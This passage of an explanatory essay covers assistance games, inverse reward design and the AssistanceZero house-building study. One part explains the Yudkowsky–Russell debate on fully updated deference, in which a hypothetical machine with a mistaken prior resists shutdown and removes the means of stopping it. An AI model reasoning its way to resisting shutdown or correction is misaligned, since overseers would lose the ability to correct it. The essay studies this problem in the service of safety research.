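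The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game.

In the blog's example, a machine thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers nothing else. When someone tries to switch it off, it has a reason to defer because it doesn't know which of the three they want. But it can do better by resisting until it finds out, and then filling the universe with those.

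Russell answers that a machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior had given every better goal a probability of zero. A sensible machine would start from a weak prior and, while it was uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. It would also treat continued observation as an action. Russell sees no problem with the machine continuing to observe if that is guaranteed to be harmless, but if observing might do harm, the machine has a reason to ask first. He adds that a small gap in the prior needn't be a disaster. If the closest goal with nonzero prior probability gives people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, the machine would still probably serve them far better than they could serve themselves.

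Yudkowsky replies that the machine will stop deferring once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown beforehand. He believes that any rule people currently know how to state would leave the machine's average estimate far from human values, and that maximising this estimate would destroy everything people care about. He agrees that a correct rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But a machine with the correct rule would be safe because it wanted the right things, and if people got the rule wrong, they still couldn't correct the machine.

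Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wants that can't be corrected. If it couldn't, resistance would do little harm. In the coffee example, if we ignore the person's privacy, an assistant with correct beliefs that reads the messages leaves them 12p better off on average than one that defers. If its prior excludes the truth, the same reasoning leads it to remove the only means of stopping it and then buy the wrong thing.

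Russell's claim about certainty holds only if the choice model is right. If the £9 special anchors people's answers and the choice model ignores this, each weekend answer of £5 lowers the probability of the true value, £3, even though the prior included it. If the assistant allows for anchoring, it may never be able to distinguish anchoring from a real taste for weekend coffee. It then remains uncertain but can learn nothing more, which is the situation Yudkowsky describes.

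The claim about 99.9% is safe because it measures the gap by its effect on people. A designer can't easily check that effect, and a goal that is right about nearly everything may not meet the standard. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, the attributes had limited resources and couldn't fall below zero. With a thousand equally important attributes, ignoring one would reduce the total value by only about 0.05%. But they prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the missing attribute can fall without limit and sacrificing it allows gains elsewhere.

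Yudkowsky's argument that the machine would resist follows from the value of information, provided that the machine has other sources of evidence and can protect itself easily. He also predicts that every known rule ends far from human values, but he doesn't derive this in the exchange. Tien and colleagues' robots are some evidence for this prediction, since their learned rewards predicted preferences very well but still led to useless behaviour. However, those robots had no posterior and couldn't ask questions. Neither side has shown how far from human values a well-designed Bayesian learner would end up. While that remains unknown, Carey's case for a means of shutdown that doesn't depend on the prior seems strong.

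### Caution about untested features

An assistant can at least avoid being confident about things that nobody has tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through it.

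Their method treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that she chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If *w* is the list of true weights on the features, *w̃* the weights she wrote and *M̃* the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, E[w^{T}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})]\big)$$

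Here ξ is a path that the robot might take if it followed the written weights, φ(ξ) lists the features of that path, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to the choice of a reward function. The training environment contains no lava, so the true weight on lava does not affect how well the written reward performs there. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior.

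The robot must then use this uncertainty when it plans. If the weight on lava is as likely to be +10 as −10, it averages to zero, and a robot that acts on the average will cross the lava if that is the quickest route. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, the robot instead samples possible weights from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. The worst case depends on what each reward is compared with, and comparing it with the average features of the training environment worked best in their tests.

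The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of each test map. When the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, the method reliably avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but later one gave the reading for grass when it detected lava and the other gave the reading for the target. The robot headed for places that both sensors identified as the target. The method also helped when the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements whose values depended on the terrain. It did worse when the designer based her reward on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the robot then had the harder task of explaining behaviour planned from these labels using a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

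This caution requires a prior that gives enough probability to untested features mattering, and a prior that strongly favors simple reward functions may give too little. Suppose the prior gives a 99% probability to lava making no difference and 1% to it carrying a heavy penalty. If the robot draws 50 samples, there is about a 60% chance that none of them includes the penalty, in which case even the worst-case rule will let the robot cross. A simplicity prior that helps an assistant learn quickly from purchases can therefore make it too confident in situations it has never seen.

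Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer. They warn that the prior still has to include something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wanted.

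### An assistant that doesn't know which house to build

The off-switch games and the lava maps are small enough to analyse almost completely. The house-building assistant described in the first section had to act without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible goals the person had. Laidlaw and colleagues placed it with a real or simulated person in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. Both gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

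The prior came from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that participants in an earlier study had built in Minecraft with no instructions about the design. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some houses that were too large and kept separate sets for training and testing. Each training game used a house from the training set, so the assistant learned from experience what houses tend to look like, without anyone having to write down a probability for each design.

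A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training, most blocks that the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm, AssistanceZero, that separates working out the goal from deciding what to do:

1. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far and estimates the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house.
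2. The network also predicts what the person will do next.
3. A search program tries out possible actions and the person's likely responses. It scores each result by the points it expects, and updates its estimate of the house after each imagined response.
4. The assistant favours the actions that the search explored most often.

The estimate changes during the search, so the assistant can account for what it expects to learn. It can't ask questions in words, but it can wait, watch, or place a block and see whether the person removes it. The assistant can start digging out a foundation early because that requires little knowledge of the house, while adding decorations requires much more.

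The network gives separate probabilities for each location, much as the hourly space had a separate price for each hour, but its estimate for one location depends on what the person has done everywhere else. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person removed one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

A simulated person then built 1,000 houses from the test set with each of several assistants:

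| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what people do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

How well an assistant performed depended on the simulated person it was trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared them with eight models of human behaviour. After three minutes, the real people had finished 25% of a house, but a model trained simply to earn points had finished 79%. Assistants trained with such near-rational models performed worst when tested with the full range of models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of the recorded people.

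Sixteen real people also tested the assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions whose order varied: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how well it learned from corrections.

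The study is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully with an enormous set of possible goals if the prior captures how the parts of a goal fit together. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when the prior is wrong. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test it with someone who wanted a bridge or a maze. The participants also built assigned houses, so they had a complete and fixed goal in front of them, which someone who wants coffee doesn't have. And a misplaced block takes one action to remove, so the assistant could easily undo a wrong guess.

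Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Written task descriptions would replace the houses, one language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask about unclear requests, since it would do better if it knew what the person meant. Its prior would depend on which tasks the designers included and how often each appeared, and nobody has a collection that describes people's wants as completely as a blueprint describes a house.
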